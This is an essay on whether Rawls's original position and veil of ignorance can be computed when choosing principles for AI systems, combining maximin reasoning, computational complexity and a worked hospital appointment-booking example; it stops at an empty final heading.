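# Can the original position be computed? The veil of ignorance as a way to choose principles for AI systems

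## The original position, the veil of ignorance and tractable computation

The original position is a thought experiment devised by the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what place they would hold in it. He calls this lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. He argues that if the conditions of the choice are fair, the principles chosen are fair too. Rawls was interested in procedure from the start of his career. His first article, from 1951, was titled "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*.

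People disagree about values, so the designers of an AI system that affects many people cannot just build in the correct ones. A fair procedure might settle which principles the system follows even if people still disagree, and the philosopher Iason Gabriel, among others, has suggested using the veil of ignorance for this. One worry is that nobody could carry out the procedure, because a chooser behind the veil would have to weigh too many possible lives in too many circumstances. Assessing this worry requires both political philosophy and the theory of computation.

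### Who chooses, and what they know

Rawls calls the choosers "the parties". They are rational in the narrow sense that economists use, which means they have consistent preferences and take effective means to their ends. They are also mutually disinterested, so each pursues its own aims without trying to help or harm the others, and they do not envy one another. In later work Rawls described them as trustees, each acting for one citizen. He did not intend this as a description of human nature. A disinterested party who might turn out to be anyone has to consider how a principle treats everyone, so self-concern behind the veil has much of the effect that benevolence would have without it.

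Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties do not know their class, social status, intelligence, strength, plan of life, religious or moral convictions, or attitude to risk. They also do not know how rich or developed their society is, or which generation they belong to. They do have general knowledge of economics, politics, psychology and how societies hold together, and Rawls sets no limit on this knowledge. They also know that goods are moderately scarce and that people make conflicting claims on them, since otherwise there would be nothing for principles of justice to settle.

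Taxes show why the veil hides particular facts. A man who knows he is wealthy may find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knows he is poor will probably propose the opposite. If neither knows whether he is rich or poor, neither can tailor the principle to his own case.

The parties do not know what they want in life, but they can still rank principles by how much each would give them of what Rawls calls primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. They prefer more of these goods to less because the goods are useful for almost any plan of life.

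The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls Rawls's veil thick. Behind a thin veil, which some utilitarians prefer, the chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances and is unaware only of which person he is. The difference affects the result. In a segregated society, a chooser behind a thin veil would count racially prejudiced preferences along with all the others, while Rawls's parties could not count them because they don't know about them.

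The agreement in the original position is hypothetical, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that such an agreement binds no one. Rawls does not claim that it does. He argues that the restrictions on the parties express conditions we already accept, or could come to accept on reflection, as reasonable limits on arguments about justice, and that the thought experiment shows what follows from them. He then checks the result against firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, and revises either side until they fit. He calls the end of this process reflective equilibrium. The authority of the chosen principles therefore depends on how the choice is described, and a procedure that changes the description needs a new justification.

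It is fair to ask whether the original position can be computed, because Rawls writes that saying the parties would choose a certain conception of justice is equivalent to saying that deliberation under certain restrictions would reach a certain conclusion. He adds that the argument could be set out more formally if necessary. Anyone must be able to take up the viewpoint at any time and arrive at the same principles. The economist Amartya Sen doubts that this would happen, because deliberation under the restrictions might leave several reasonable sets of principles, in which case the procedure would have no single output to compute.

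### Two principles and three rules

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, speech and association, the vote, and protection from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The second of these conditions is called the difference principle. Liberty takes priority over opportunity, and opportunity over the difference principle, so once a society can secure equal liberties, it may not accept unequal ones in exchange for higher incomes.

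Under the difference principle, if entrepreneurs start life with better prospects than unskilled workers, the inequality is just only if removing it would leave the workers even worse off. This might be the case if the prospect of high rewards makes the economy more productive. Rawls does not say how often this is true, but he requires anyone who defends the inequality to show it. The parties reach the principle by starting from an equal division, because none of them has grounds to expect more than an equal share or to accept less. But they can all see that some inequalities would make everyone better off, and those who would gain least have something like a veto.

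Rawls compares this reasoning with maximin, a rule for decisions under uncertainty by which a chooser takes the option whose worst outcome is best. The rule suits a person designing a society in which an enemy will assign him his place. Under the main rival rule, the chooser takes the option with the highest average. The invented figures below give the share of primary goods that people in three positions would receive under two principles.

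| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Principle B | 2 | 7 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

Maximin selects A, because 4 is more than 2. The average selects B, because 7 is more than 5. The averages in the table assume that the positions hold equal numbers of people. If Position 1, the worst position, holds a share *p* of the population and the other two divide the rest equally, B's average exceeds A's by 4 − 6*p*, so the average also selects A when *p* is more than two thirds. Maximin doesn't depend on these shares, so it would select A even if Position 1 held one person in a million.

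Because maximin ignores numbers and odds, it is a strange rule for most purposes, as Rawls acknowledges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of a choice between a lottery that pays either 0 or *n* and another that pays either 1/*n* or 1. With *n* at 1,000, maximin gives up a chance of 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth. Rawls thinks the rule is reasonable only under three conditions: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. In the table, suppose that nobody can live decently on less than 3. Then A guarantees a decent life and B does not, so the 12 in the corner is less attractive. If 1 were plenty, the case for A would be much weaker. Rawls later said that the missing probabilities play only a minor part in his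 argument, which depends mainly on the other two conditions.

Maximin uses only the worst outcome in each row, so it can leave ties. If Principle A is amended to give 4, 6 and 6, its worst outcome is still 4, and maximin ranks the two versions equally even though the change makes nobody worse off. Leximin compares the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on, so it ranks the amended version higher. Rawls states a version of the difference principle in this form, which he calls lexical, but he expected it to matter rarely. He thought that when the better off stand to gain a lot, there will be some way to pass part of the gain to the worst off.

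Rawls also distinguished the difference principle from maximin, though economists often use the names interchangeably. Maximin is a rule for a person choosing under uncertainty. The difference principle is a standard for the main institutions of a society, and it applies only after liberty and opportunity are secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Rawls used the maximin argument chiefly to defend equal liberties and fair opportunity, and that the difference principle needs other arguments. A program therefore does not apply Rawls's theory merely by maximising the smallest number in a table.

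### Counting steps

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Researchers measure time in elementary steps, because a newer machine runs each step faster but a given method still takes about the same number of steps. Researchers then study how that number grows with the size of the input, usually for the input of each size that takes the most steps.

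Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to introduce computational complexity. One customer judges each ingredient by itself and takes the ones he likes, so 1,000 ingredients require 1,000 judgements. But he may like both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes and detest them together. A customer who imagines every possible combination to find the best one must consider 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 salads for *n* ingredients. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one per second.

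The cautious customer's work grows polynomially: some fixed power of the input size, such as *n* or *n*² or *n*³, bounds the number of steps. The perfectionist's work grows exponentially, with the input size in the exponent. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. This is a convention, and a rough one, since a bound of *n*<sup>50</sup> would be useless in practice and an exponential method may do perfectly well for ten ingredients. Still, it tracks a real difference. Every new ingredient doubles the number of salads, so a computer twice as fast can handle just one ingredient more. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke's text has 37 billion years for the last figure, which is a slip.)

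For many problems, nobody knows whether a fast method exists. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly a given target. Anyone can check a proposed selection by adding it up, but no known method finds one in polynomial time for every list. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved this conjecture (P ≠ NP).

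An undecidable problem is harder still, because no algorithm can solve every case of it, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. An NP-hard problem like the salad problem can at least be solved in principle, and for some such problems a polynomial-time method will find an answer within a guaranteed distance of the best one.

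### Many cases and no method

It is easy to confuse the claims that a problem has infinitely many cases, that it has exponentially many, and that no efficient method solves it. Only the last is about difficulty. A problem with infinitely or exponentially many cases can still have an efficient solution, as finding the shortest route on a road map does.

A map has a start in the west, a destination in the east, and 20 columns of three towns each between them. A road runs from every town to each of the three towns in the next column, and the map has 177 roads in total. A driver heading steadily east has 3<sup>20</sup> possible routes, or about 3.5 billion. Each further column adds only nine roads but triples the number of routes, so the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of columns.

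Finding the shortest one is nevertheless quick. One method starts at the first column and labels each town with the length of the road that leads to it. Three roads enter each town in the next column. For each road, the method adds its length to the number at its western end, then labels the town with the smallest of the three sums and records which road gave it. It repeats this column by column until the destination has a number, which is the length of the shortest route. Tracing the recorded roads back from the destination gives the route. The method examines each of the 177 roads once.

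It can ignore billions of routes because the problem has structure. If the best route passes through a certain town, its first part must be a shortest way to that town, since otherwise the driver could improve the whole route by substituting a shorter one. So it is enough to keep one number per town, the shortest distance to it. The salad bar has no such structure if tastes can combine in any way at all. A customer who knows the best salad from ten ingredients can't tell how an eleventh would change it, and any untried combination could be the best, so a perfectionist has to try them all.

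An infinite number of possibilities doesn't necessarily make a problem intractable either. If traffic runs both ways on the same map, a driver can circle through the same towns any number of times before arriving, so there are infinitely many possible journeys. But circling never shortens a trip, so a method for finding the shortest route can ignore it. In 1959 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published such a method, which works on any ordinary road map and takes a number of steps that grows at most roughly with the square of the number of towns.

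If the question becomes finding the shortest tour that visits every town once and returns home, the efficient method no longer works. The best way to continue now depends on which towns the driver has already visited, and one number per town cannot record that. This is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. The number of tours is still finite, but twenty towns with a road between each pair allow about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> of them. NP-hardness describes the problem in general, and particular maps can still be easy. For example, the best tour is obvious if the twenty towns lie on a single ring road with no short cuts.

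## The objection that the chooser has too much to evaluate

The objection is that a chooser behind the veil would have too many lives and circumstances to weigh. The numbered argument below is a reconstruction, because there seems to be no standard published statement of the objection.

1. Behind the veil, the chooser does not know which position he will occupy or in which situations the principles will apply.
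2. Which principle he should choose therefore depends on how every position would fare in every situation under every available principle.
3. These combinations are astronomically many, and there may be no limit to their number.
4. So making the choice takes more work than any mind or machine could do.
5. A choice that nobody can make cannot settle which principles an AI system should follow.
6. So the original position cannot settle which principles an AI system should follow.

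The opening premise is a fair reading of Rawls, whose parties know too little about themselves and their society to rule out many positions or situations in advance. But the inference from a large number of combinations to a large amount of work is doubtful. The road map had 3.5 billion routes, and finding the shortest was still quick.

### The choice as a table

Suppose a hospital wants a principle for an AI system that books its appointments. Under Principle A, the system books patients in the order they ask. Under Principle B, an urgent patient may take a routine patient's place. The invented figures below show how well two kinds of patient fare under each principle, in a normal week and in an epidemic.

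| | Urgent, normal week | Urgent, epidemic | Routine, normal week | Routine, epidemic | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Principle B | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Under maximin, the chooser selects B. If he had looked only at normal weeks, the worst outcome would have been 6 under both principles, and he would have had no reason to prefer either one.

In general, let *P* be the set of available principles, *N* the set of positions and *S* the set of situations. Let *V*(*p*, *i*, *s*) be how well the holder of position *i* fares in situation *s* under principle *p*. The maximin choice is the *p* that achieves

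max<sub>*p* ∈ *P*</sub> min<sub>*i* ∈ *N*, *s* ∈ *S*</sub> *V*(*p*, *i*, *s*).

Enumeration means calculating *V* for every combination, which takes |*P*| × |*N*| × |*S*| evaluations, where the bars stand for the number of members in a set. The hospital's table needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 evaluations.

A real charter would offer more than two options. Suppose it has 20 clauses, and the chooser can accept or reject each one. One clause might let the system consider a patient's age, and another might send patients who miss an appointment to the back of the queue. There are then 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible charters. Suppose they affect 100 positions, including nurses, carers and patients without a telephone. Finally, let 30 yes/no features describe a situation, such as whether there is an epidemic and whether the buses are running. That makes 2<sup>30</sup>, or 1,073,741,824, situations.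 Enumeration takes

1,048,576 × 100 × 1,073,741,824 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup>

evaluations, or some 3.6 years at a billion a second. With ten more features it would take over 3,600 years.

A hospital might accept a 3.6-year computation for a charter that it expects to keep for decades, and a million computers sharing the work would finish in about two minutes. But each new clause or feature doubles the work, so with twenty more features even the million computers would need 3.7 years. Adding ten more positions would add only about four months to the original 3.6 years.

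Replacing maximin with an average would not make the table smaller. Stenseke compares the two rules on a written-out table of actions and their possible outcomes, and finds that both take a number of steps proportional to the number of entries. Maximin does allow one shortcut, because once the chooser has found a charter whose worst outcome is 3, he can drop any other charter as soon as he sees that it gives somebody 3 or less. In the luckiest case, he would start with the best charter and reject each of the others after checking one entry. But he would still have to check the best charter in all 107 billion combinations of position and situation to be sure of its worst outcome, and every new feature would double that number too.

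### Four sources of difficulty

The chooser's task in the charter example is easier than it would be in practice, because somebody has already written the clauses and listed the positions and features, and each evaluation takes only a billionth of a second.

In practice the chooser never has a complete list of principles. People can word principles however they like, and limiting the length helps little, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10<sup>30</sup> strings of ten words (most of them nonsense). With no limit on length there may not even be a best principle, because someone might always be able to improve on the current one by adding another exception. If a principle can be any computer program, the problem may be undecidable. Stenseke applies Rice's theorem to moral language. Under this theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property,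 unless all programs have the property or none do. So no general method could tell, for every booking program, whether it would ever turn away an urgent patient. But the theorem concerns unrestricted programs. If a program must finish within a fixed number of steps and can receive only finitely many inputs, a computer can test it on all of them, though this may be slow.

The number of positions grows quickly once they include what people want from life, which the veil also hides. If ten yes/no convictions affect how well a person fares, the charter's 100 positions become 102,400. Rawls avoids this by comparing shares of primary goods, but a chooser who wants to judge each life by that person's own values cannot do this. Stenseke counts the steps in a similar task, a version of the Golden Rule in which an agent checks its possible actions against everyone's preferences. The number of steps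 is the number of actions times preferences per person times people. For two actions, five preferences and 8 billion people, that is 80 billion steps, which a computer doing a billion a second would finish in 80 seconds. This assumes that the agent already knows how each action affects everyone's preferences, which Stenseke points out is hard to learn even for a small group. So the chooser here mostly lacks information, which a faster computer would not supply.

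Time adds possibilities. The 30 features could describe a single moment or one yes/no event a year over thirty years. The order of events may matter too, since a staff shortage during an epidemic does more harm than one that ends before the epidemic starts. Stenseke shows that four possible actions make 15 plans if their order doesn't matter and 64 if it does.

Forecasting is much easier if the next state of affairs depends only on the present one, which mathematicians call the Markov property. The forecaster can then ignore how the hospital reached its present state, just as the route-finding method could ignore how the driver reached a town. This works less well if the present state is partly hidden. Stenseke reports that for a decision-maker who sees only part of the state, finding the best policy over a limited period is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial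 amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. Over an unlimited period, the problem is undecidable. These results apply to finding the best of all possible policies, whereas a chooser comparing a few principles only has to forecast where each one leads, which is often easier.

The remaining difficulty is how long a single evaluation takes. If each evaluation took one second instead of a billionth, enumerating the charters would take 3.6 billion years, and a second is not long for predicting how people will respond to a rule. Suppose that patients who miss an appointment go to the back of the queue. Some will take more care to turn up, and others may stop booking. Their choice depends partly on the length of the queue, which depends on what everyone else does.

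Game theorists usually handle such cases by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one, but researchers know no polynomial-time method for finding one in general, even with two players. Such a method does exist for two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. According to Stenseke's survey, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives everyone at least a certain amount is NP-complete. That question is close to the one a maximin chooser would ask about a principle.

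People can also coordinate on a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights. If each person does best by following the signal when the others do, they are in a correlated equilibrium, and a computer can find one in polynomial time. But many games are too large to write out as a table, and for most kinds of these, finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is again NP-hard. Stenseke suggests designing systems in which good equilibria are easy to find, instead of searching for them in arbitrary systems. A chooser of principles could follow this advice and prefer rules whose effects he can predict.

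The chooser's task is also easier because the people he has to predict are not perfect reasoners. In theory, a player considers what the other player thinks he will do, what she thinks he thinks she will do, and so on. In one modelling method, a player who considers four models of the other player at each of four levels has 256 decision problems to solve, each hard in itself, compared with 16 at two levels. Stenseke cites research by the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues, who fitted a model to data from many games and estimated that people reason about 1.5 levels deep on average. Other experimenters have found games in which every participant reasoned at the highest level available, so this reduction isn't guaranteed.

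Rawls removes part of the forecasting problem by having the parties assume that everyone will comply perfectly with the principles they choose (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Original Position*). The parties therefore don't have to predict who will cheat, but they would still have to predict what people do within the rules, such as whether patients give up booking appointments.

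A chooser might try to save effort by deciding in advance how much thought to give each evaluation. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), a paper on decision theory with costly computation, models a decision-maker who chooses among programs that differ in running time and in the quality of their answers. For example, most people asked whether a number is prime, with no computer and the option to pass, would answer only the simple cases. But choosing a program also takes thought, which has to be counted in the total effort, because the decision-maker needs beliefs about how long each program will run and how good its answer will be. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which applies similar ideas to game theory, acknowledges that its framework does not count the effort players spend working out which program is best.

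### Why a large table may need little work

As on the road map, the chooser can skip most of the possibilities if *V* has a suitable structure. Suppose that each of the charter's 30 features, such as an epidemic or a bus strike, can only make things worse for everybody. The worst situation is the one in which all 30 are present, so the chooser can ignore the other billion or so. He has 1,048,576 × 100 evaluations left, which take about a tenth of a second. If some features harm patients and help nurses, or the reverse, each position has its own worst situation, but the number of evaluations stays the same. The shortcut also works for infinitely many situations. The hospital's budget might be any amount between £10 million and £20 million, but if nobody ever does better when there is less money, only the £10 million case matters.

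The clauses may also divide into independent groups. Suppose the charter has four chapters of five clauses, and each chapter affects a different 25 of the 100 positions. The chooser can then settle each chapter separately, because the clauses in one don't affect the worst outcome in another. Each chapter has 32 possible versions, so with a single worst situation per position, the whole choice takes 4 × 32 × 25 = 3,200 evaluations, compared with 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> entries in the full table.

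Some kinds of structure help one rule for choosing more than another. Suppose each clause makes each position better or worse off by a fixed amount, whatever the other clauses are. A chooser who wants the highest average (with equal numbers in each position) can then consider each clause separately and adopt it if its effects across all positions add up to more than zero. With 20 clauses and 100 positions, he needs only 2,000 numbers.

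A maximin chooser may face a harder problem, even with only two positions. Suppose Position 1 starts with nothing, Position 2 starts with 100, and each clause transfers a fixed sum from Position 2 to Position 1. The worst-off person does best if the transfers add up to exactly 50. If the available transfers are 7, 12, 18, 23 and 31, the chooser can adopt the clauses for 7, 12 and 31. But finding out whether such a selection exists for any list of sums and any starting amount is the subset-sum problem, which has no known polynomial-time method. So the two rules take about equally long to apply to a written-out table, but can take very different amounts of time when a short description replaces the table.

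Even this problem is easy if the numbers are small. The chooser writes down the totals from 0 to 100 and marks 0 as reachable. He then takes the clauses one at a time, and for each total he has already marked, he also marks the total he gets by adding the new clause's transfer. With 20 clauses this takes about 2,000 steps, while there are about a million possible charters. As with the road map, the chooser only needs to know which totals he can reach, not which clauses produced them. The method fails if the sums have fifty digits, because there are too many totals to write down. It also becomes impractical with many positions, because the chooser then has to record combinations of totals, with one total for each position.

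At the other extreme, *V* might have no pattern. In the worst case, any method would then have to check every entry, so the number of combinations would determine the amount of work. The argument that having many situations makes the choice intractable is therefore valid only if it also assumes that *V* has no structure the chooser can use. Nobody has shown this for the principles people actually argue about, and it probably varies among them. A rule about reminders and a rule about wheelchair access may hardly affect each other, whereas the rules about priority all govern the same appointments.

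### The complexity of ethics in general

Stenseke defends a much broader claim, that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He asks how long a computer would need, in the worst case, to find exact solutions to problems posed by the main ethical theories, and he assumes that P ≠ NP.

He begins with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes, and at first gives the machine an oracle that reports the value of any outcome in one step. Choosing the best single action is then easy, even if the machine weighs several values for each action, such as pleasure and fairness, provided they add up. Choosing the best combination of actions takes exponential time, for the same reason as choosing the perfect salad does. Without the oracle, the machine has to work out what causes what. One common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event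 depends on other events. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. The exact calculation takes only polynomial time if the network forms a simple chain.

Deontology judges actions by rules and duties, and many writers on machine ethics suppose that it needs less computation. Stenseke cites one study in which checking whether a plan was permissible took linear time under a deontological principle, while the utilitarian check was PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. A machine that stored the right action for every possible input would need only one step to act. But he argues that this comparison leaves out the work of compiling the rules and making sure they fit each case. Human laws seem simple to follow partly because courts, lawyers and police do much of this work.

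For virtue ethics, Stenseke examines learning rather than trying to compute character, since a virtuous agent has to learn from experience. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method outperforms the others across all possible worlds. Suppose a program predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, every method has an expected error rate of one half. A program can do better only by assuming something about the weather. In ethics, people would have to choose such assumptions for the machine and justify them.

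Together, these results are strong evidence that no machine could efficiently find the best action in every case the theories allow. Their implications for a particular moral problem are less clear, because a general tool can be intractable even when many of the problems people use it for are easy, as the chain-shaped networks show. Stenseke plausibly assumes that real ethical problems contain at least as much information as his simplified versions, but the extra information may include structure that makes a problem easier. He acknowledges that hard problems can be manageable when the input is small or when only one part of it causes the exponential growth, and that his results may matter little for many practical systems.

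None of his results is about the original position. He discusses contractualism, the view that principles are justified if everyone would agree to them or if nobody could reasonably reject them, and names Rawls as an example. He mentions the original position once, while explaining how contractualists differ from followers of Thomas Hobbes, who derive morality from self-interest. But he does not define a choice behind a veil, give a method for making it or say how long it would take. His work on equilibria and the Golden Rule comes closest. He considers a version of the Golden Rule that covers a person's general behaviour, including how that person would want others to apply the rule, and concludes that analysing it would require a computational description of an adult human.

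Most of his machines also have a different task from Rawls's parties. They have to decide how to act, sometimes very quickly, as in his example of a self-driving ambulance. The parties choose principles once, for many later decisions, so they can take far longer to choose. A hospital could spend a year choosing its charter as long as the booking system can then apply it in seconds.

Stenseke also proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, which states that human moral thought and behaviour are subject to the limits of tractable computation. He presents it as a hypothesis, and it depends on a model of human cognition that researchers have not yet agreed on. He concludes from it that if a theory is meant to guide people's actions, they should be able to solve the problems it sets with the time, memory and knowledge they have, and that philosophers should revise the theory if they can't. He thinks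 the thesis could also help to settle blame, by separating people who acted badly from people who faced a problem they could not solve. If he is right, the objection's fifth line has some support, since a choice that nobody can make is poor guidance.

One reply is that a theory can be a correct standard without being a method of deciding. As Stenseke notes, the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard of right action and did not expect people to calculate with it on every occasion. The original position might likewise explain what makes principles fair even if nobody could work through the choice. But this would be little use to the hospital, which would know that the right charter is the one the parties would choose without knowing which one that is. Rawls could not easily accept the reply either, since he wants anyone to be able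 to take up the parties' viewpoint.

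## Rawls's short list and other limits on the parties' task

Rawls wanted anyone to be able to take up the parties' viewpoint, so he gave the parties a task that a person could finish. He answers the objection that people should choose principles using all the knowledge they have partly by saying that any theory needs simplifications. He doesn't count the steps in the task, but most of his simplifications reduce the number of principles, positions or situations that a chooser would have to evaluate, and each also leaves something out.

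### A list in place of every possible principle

Rawls writes that the parties would ideally choose among all possible conceptions of justice. A conception is a set of principles with any rules for ranking them. But somebody would first have to describe the conceptions to the parties. The parties might overlook the best one, and it is hard to say what intellectual powers they would need to be sure of thinking of it. There may not even be a best one. Early in the book, Rawls assumes "for the present" that the choice has a solution.

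He therefore gives the parties a short list and asks them to agree unanimously on the best item. It contains five families:

- Rawls's own two principles
- mixed conceptions, which keep equal liberty but replace the second principle with a version of average utility
- classical teleological conceptions, which tell society to maximise one good, such as happiness or human excellence
- intuitionist conceptions, which balance several principles against each other
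- egoism

The parties compare the conceptions in pairs. Five families make ten pairs, but showing that one family is best takes only the four comparisons that involve it. Egoism then drops out on formal grounds. "Everyone is to serve my interests" needs a pronoun or a name, which a general principle may not contain, and "everyone may do as he pleases" doesn't rank conflicting claims. That leaves four families and six pairs, three of which involve Rawls's principles. In the chapter on the original position, Rawls spends most of his effort on two comparisons, with classical and with average utilitarianism.

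If the hospital's board drafted a list of four complete charters instead of allowing every combination of 20 clauses, enumeration would take about seven minutes rather than 3.6 years.

Rawls keeps the list short by excluding conceptions that prescribe different principles for different circumstances. If a conception could assign any of four sets of principles to each of ten kinds of society, there would be 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, such conceptions. Rawls says admitting them would make the problem very complicated, if not unmanageable. He also thinks they leave their basis unstated, because some further principle must explain why each set suits its circumstances, and the parties should judge that principle directly. For example, a hospital that treats urgent patients first in an epidemic and takes patients in order otherwise presumably has a reason that covers both cases, such as limiting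 the harm from waiting.

Everyone must also be able to understand the principles and use them in deliberation, which limits how complex they can be. Rawls wants the argument for the principles to be simple too. Other things equal, he prefers a conception whose choice does not depend on "elaborate calculations in the light of a vast array of theoretically defined possibilities", and he believes this favours his two principles over utilitarianism. So he would count the need for heavy computation against a conception even if somebody could do the computation.

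Rawls admits that nobody can enumerate all possible conceptions of justice, but he thinks one could still be best. Suppose the parties care about only two features of a society: how much equal liberty it has, and how far its inequalities serve the common good and soften the effects of luck. If the principle of equal liberty does best on the first, and the difference principle (with fair opportunity) does best on the second, then the two principles are the best possible, apart from the question of which takes priority. The parties could know this without examining the alternatives, just as a mathematician can prove that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter without measuring the others. But the argument works only if no other feature matters. Rawls does not try to show this, and claims only that the parties would choose his principles from the list.

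### Fewer positions and a single chooser

Comparing shares of primary goods keeps the hospital's positions at 100, because the chooser doesn't ask what each person wants the goods for. Rawls concedes that some people may turn out not to want a larger share, for religious or other reasons, but answers that nobody has to accept one. That answer covers the monk who has no use for a higher income, but it doesn't help a patient who needs more than others to reach the same result, such as one who cannot leave home and gains little from an equal share of appointments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls simplified by setting aside questions about disability, the family and international justice, and returned to these "problems of extension" late in his career.

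Rawls also groups people into representative positions. Each person counts as an equal citizen and as the holder of a place in the distribution of income and wealth. He suggests defining the least advantaged as either everyone with about the income of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone below half the median. He accepts that any such line is somewhat arbitrary. If the hospital merged its 100 positions into five, its seven minutes would fall to about 21 seconds. But a maximin rule applied to groups would miss a person who does very badly in a group whose typical member does well.

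Reducing the parties to one chooser removes the work of bargaining. The count of principles, positions and situations covers only the work of a single chooser. Real negotiators would also have to consider each other's demands, threats and possible alliances, and 100 negotiators can form about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> groups. Behind the veil, all the parties have the same information and reason in the same way, so an argument that convinces one convinces all. Rawls can therefore treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. He imagines a referee who carries proposals between the parties and forbids coalitions, but notes that the referee is unnecessary.

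In section 24 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls writes that without these limits on knowledge the bargaining problem would be "hopelessly complicated", and that even if a solution existed in theory, nobody could at present determine it. He gives no calculation to support this, and some bargains between people who know their own interests can be solved. In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite worked out how two musicians who disturb each other should divide their evenings. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both of them play at once than have neither play, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to the noise. Matthew therefore has the stronger threat, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls objects that Matthew's willingness to tolerate noise is no reason to give him more evenings. The veil therefore both simplifies the problem and prevents people from using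 such bargaining advantages, and a computer that could solve every bargaining problem would make it unnecessary only for the first purpose.

Parties who reason identically can also reach an unfair agreement. They know that they are contemporaries, so they could all agree to save nothing for later generations. Rawls has to change their motives and add a further condition to prevent this.

### Institutions before details

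Rawls's principles apply to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main institutions, such as the constitution, the economic system and the family. The parties don't evaluate every sale, wage or promotion. Feinberg, in *Justice, Fairness and Rationality*, a 1972 review of Rawls's book, explains this with gambling. If the rules of a game are fair and everyone follows them, the result is fair whoever wins, so nobody needs to inspect each result. Feinberg doubts that this reasoning covers every case. People are sometimes more certain that a particular outcome is unjust than that the system behind it is fair, and societies have equity courts and ombudsmen to correct such outcomes.

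A hospital's booking charter is not part of the basic structure. Rawls lists the rules of associations as a separate subject, which would create a different initial situation. A designer may still put hospital patients behind a veil, but can't assume that they would choose the two principles, because Rawls argued for those principles as terms for a whole society.

Assuming that everyone complies further reduces the number of situations the parties must consider. If people might either keep or widely break each of 30 rules, there would be over a billion patterns of compliance, and Rawls considers only one. The philosopher Charles Mills objected that principles chosen for a perfectly just society cannot assess injustice in a racist one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* replies that Rawls intended his principles to measure how far actual societies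 fall short, and left the repair of those societies to another part of the theory. For the hospital, a charter that lets urgent patients go first may be the best one if everyone is honest, but a poor one if patients learn to exaggerate their symptoms.

Rawls also sets aside some extreme situations. Feinberg imagines an innovation that greatly enriches people who are already well off and costs poorer people a penny a year. The difference principle forbids it, and Feinberg doubts that this is obviously right. Rawls had already replied to examples of this kind by saying that the principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities, which equal liberty and open opportunities would keep from arising. But Feinberg points out that Rawls does not accept a similar defense from utilitarians. When they say their principle would never in practice require taking away anyone's liberty, he answers that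 the parties might as well guarantee their liberty outright. The chooser considers remote situations when judging one principle and ignores them when judging another, and this can decide the comparison.

Rawls's four-stage sequence postpones most of the remaining detail. Once the parties have chosen principles, they design a constitution and then make laws, and finally judges and officials apply the rules to particular cases. The veil lifts gradually, so the framers of the constitution learn general facts about their own society, but full knowledge of individual cases comes only at the last stage. Decisions at each stage must be consistent with those made earlier.

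Suppose the hospital divided its 20 clauses into four stages of five. It would compare 32 versions at each stage, or 128 in all, instead of 1,048,576 complete charters. This finds the best charter only if the board never has reason to change an earlier clause when it reaches a later one. If the board commits itself to telephone booking and then discovers that the fairest queueing rule works only for patients who come in person, it must either accept a worse charter or go back. Rawls expects some movement back and forth between the constitution and the laws. Every return adds work, and a board that always reconsidered everything would end up enumerating all the complete charters.

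Postponement also leaves many conflicts between basic liberties for legislatures and courts to settle by weighing reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls has no algorithm for these conflicts, such as the one between free speech and personal security in cases of hate speech. A program that had only the two principles could not resolve them.

### The best principle on the list

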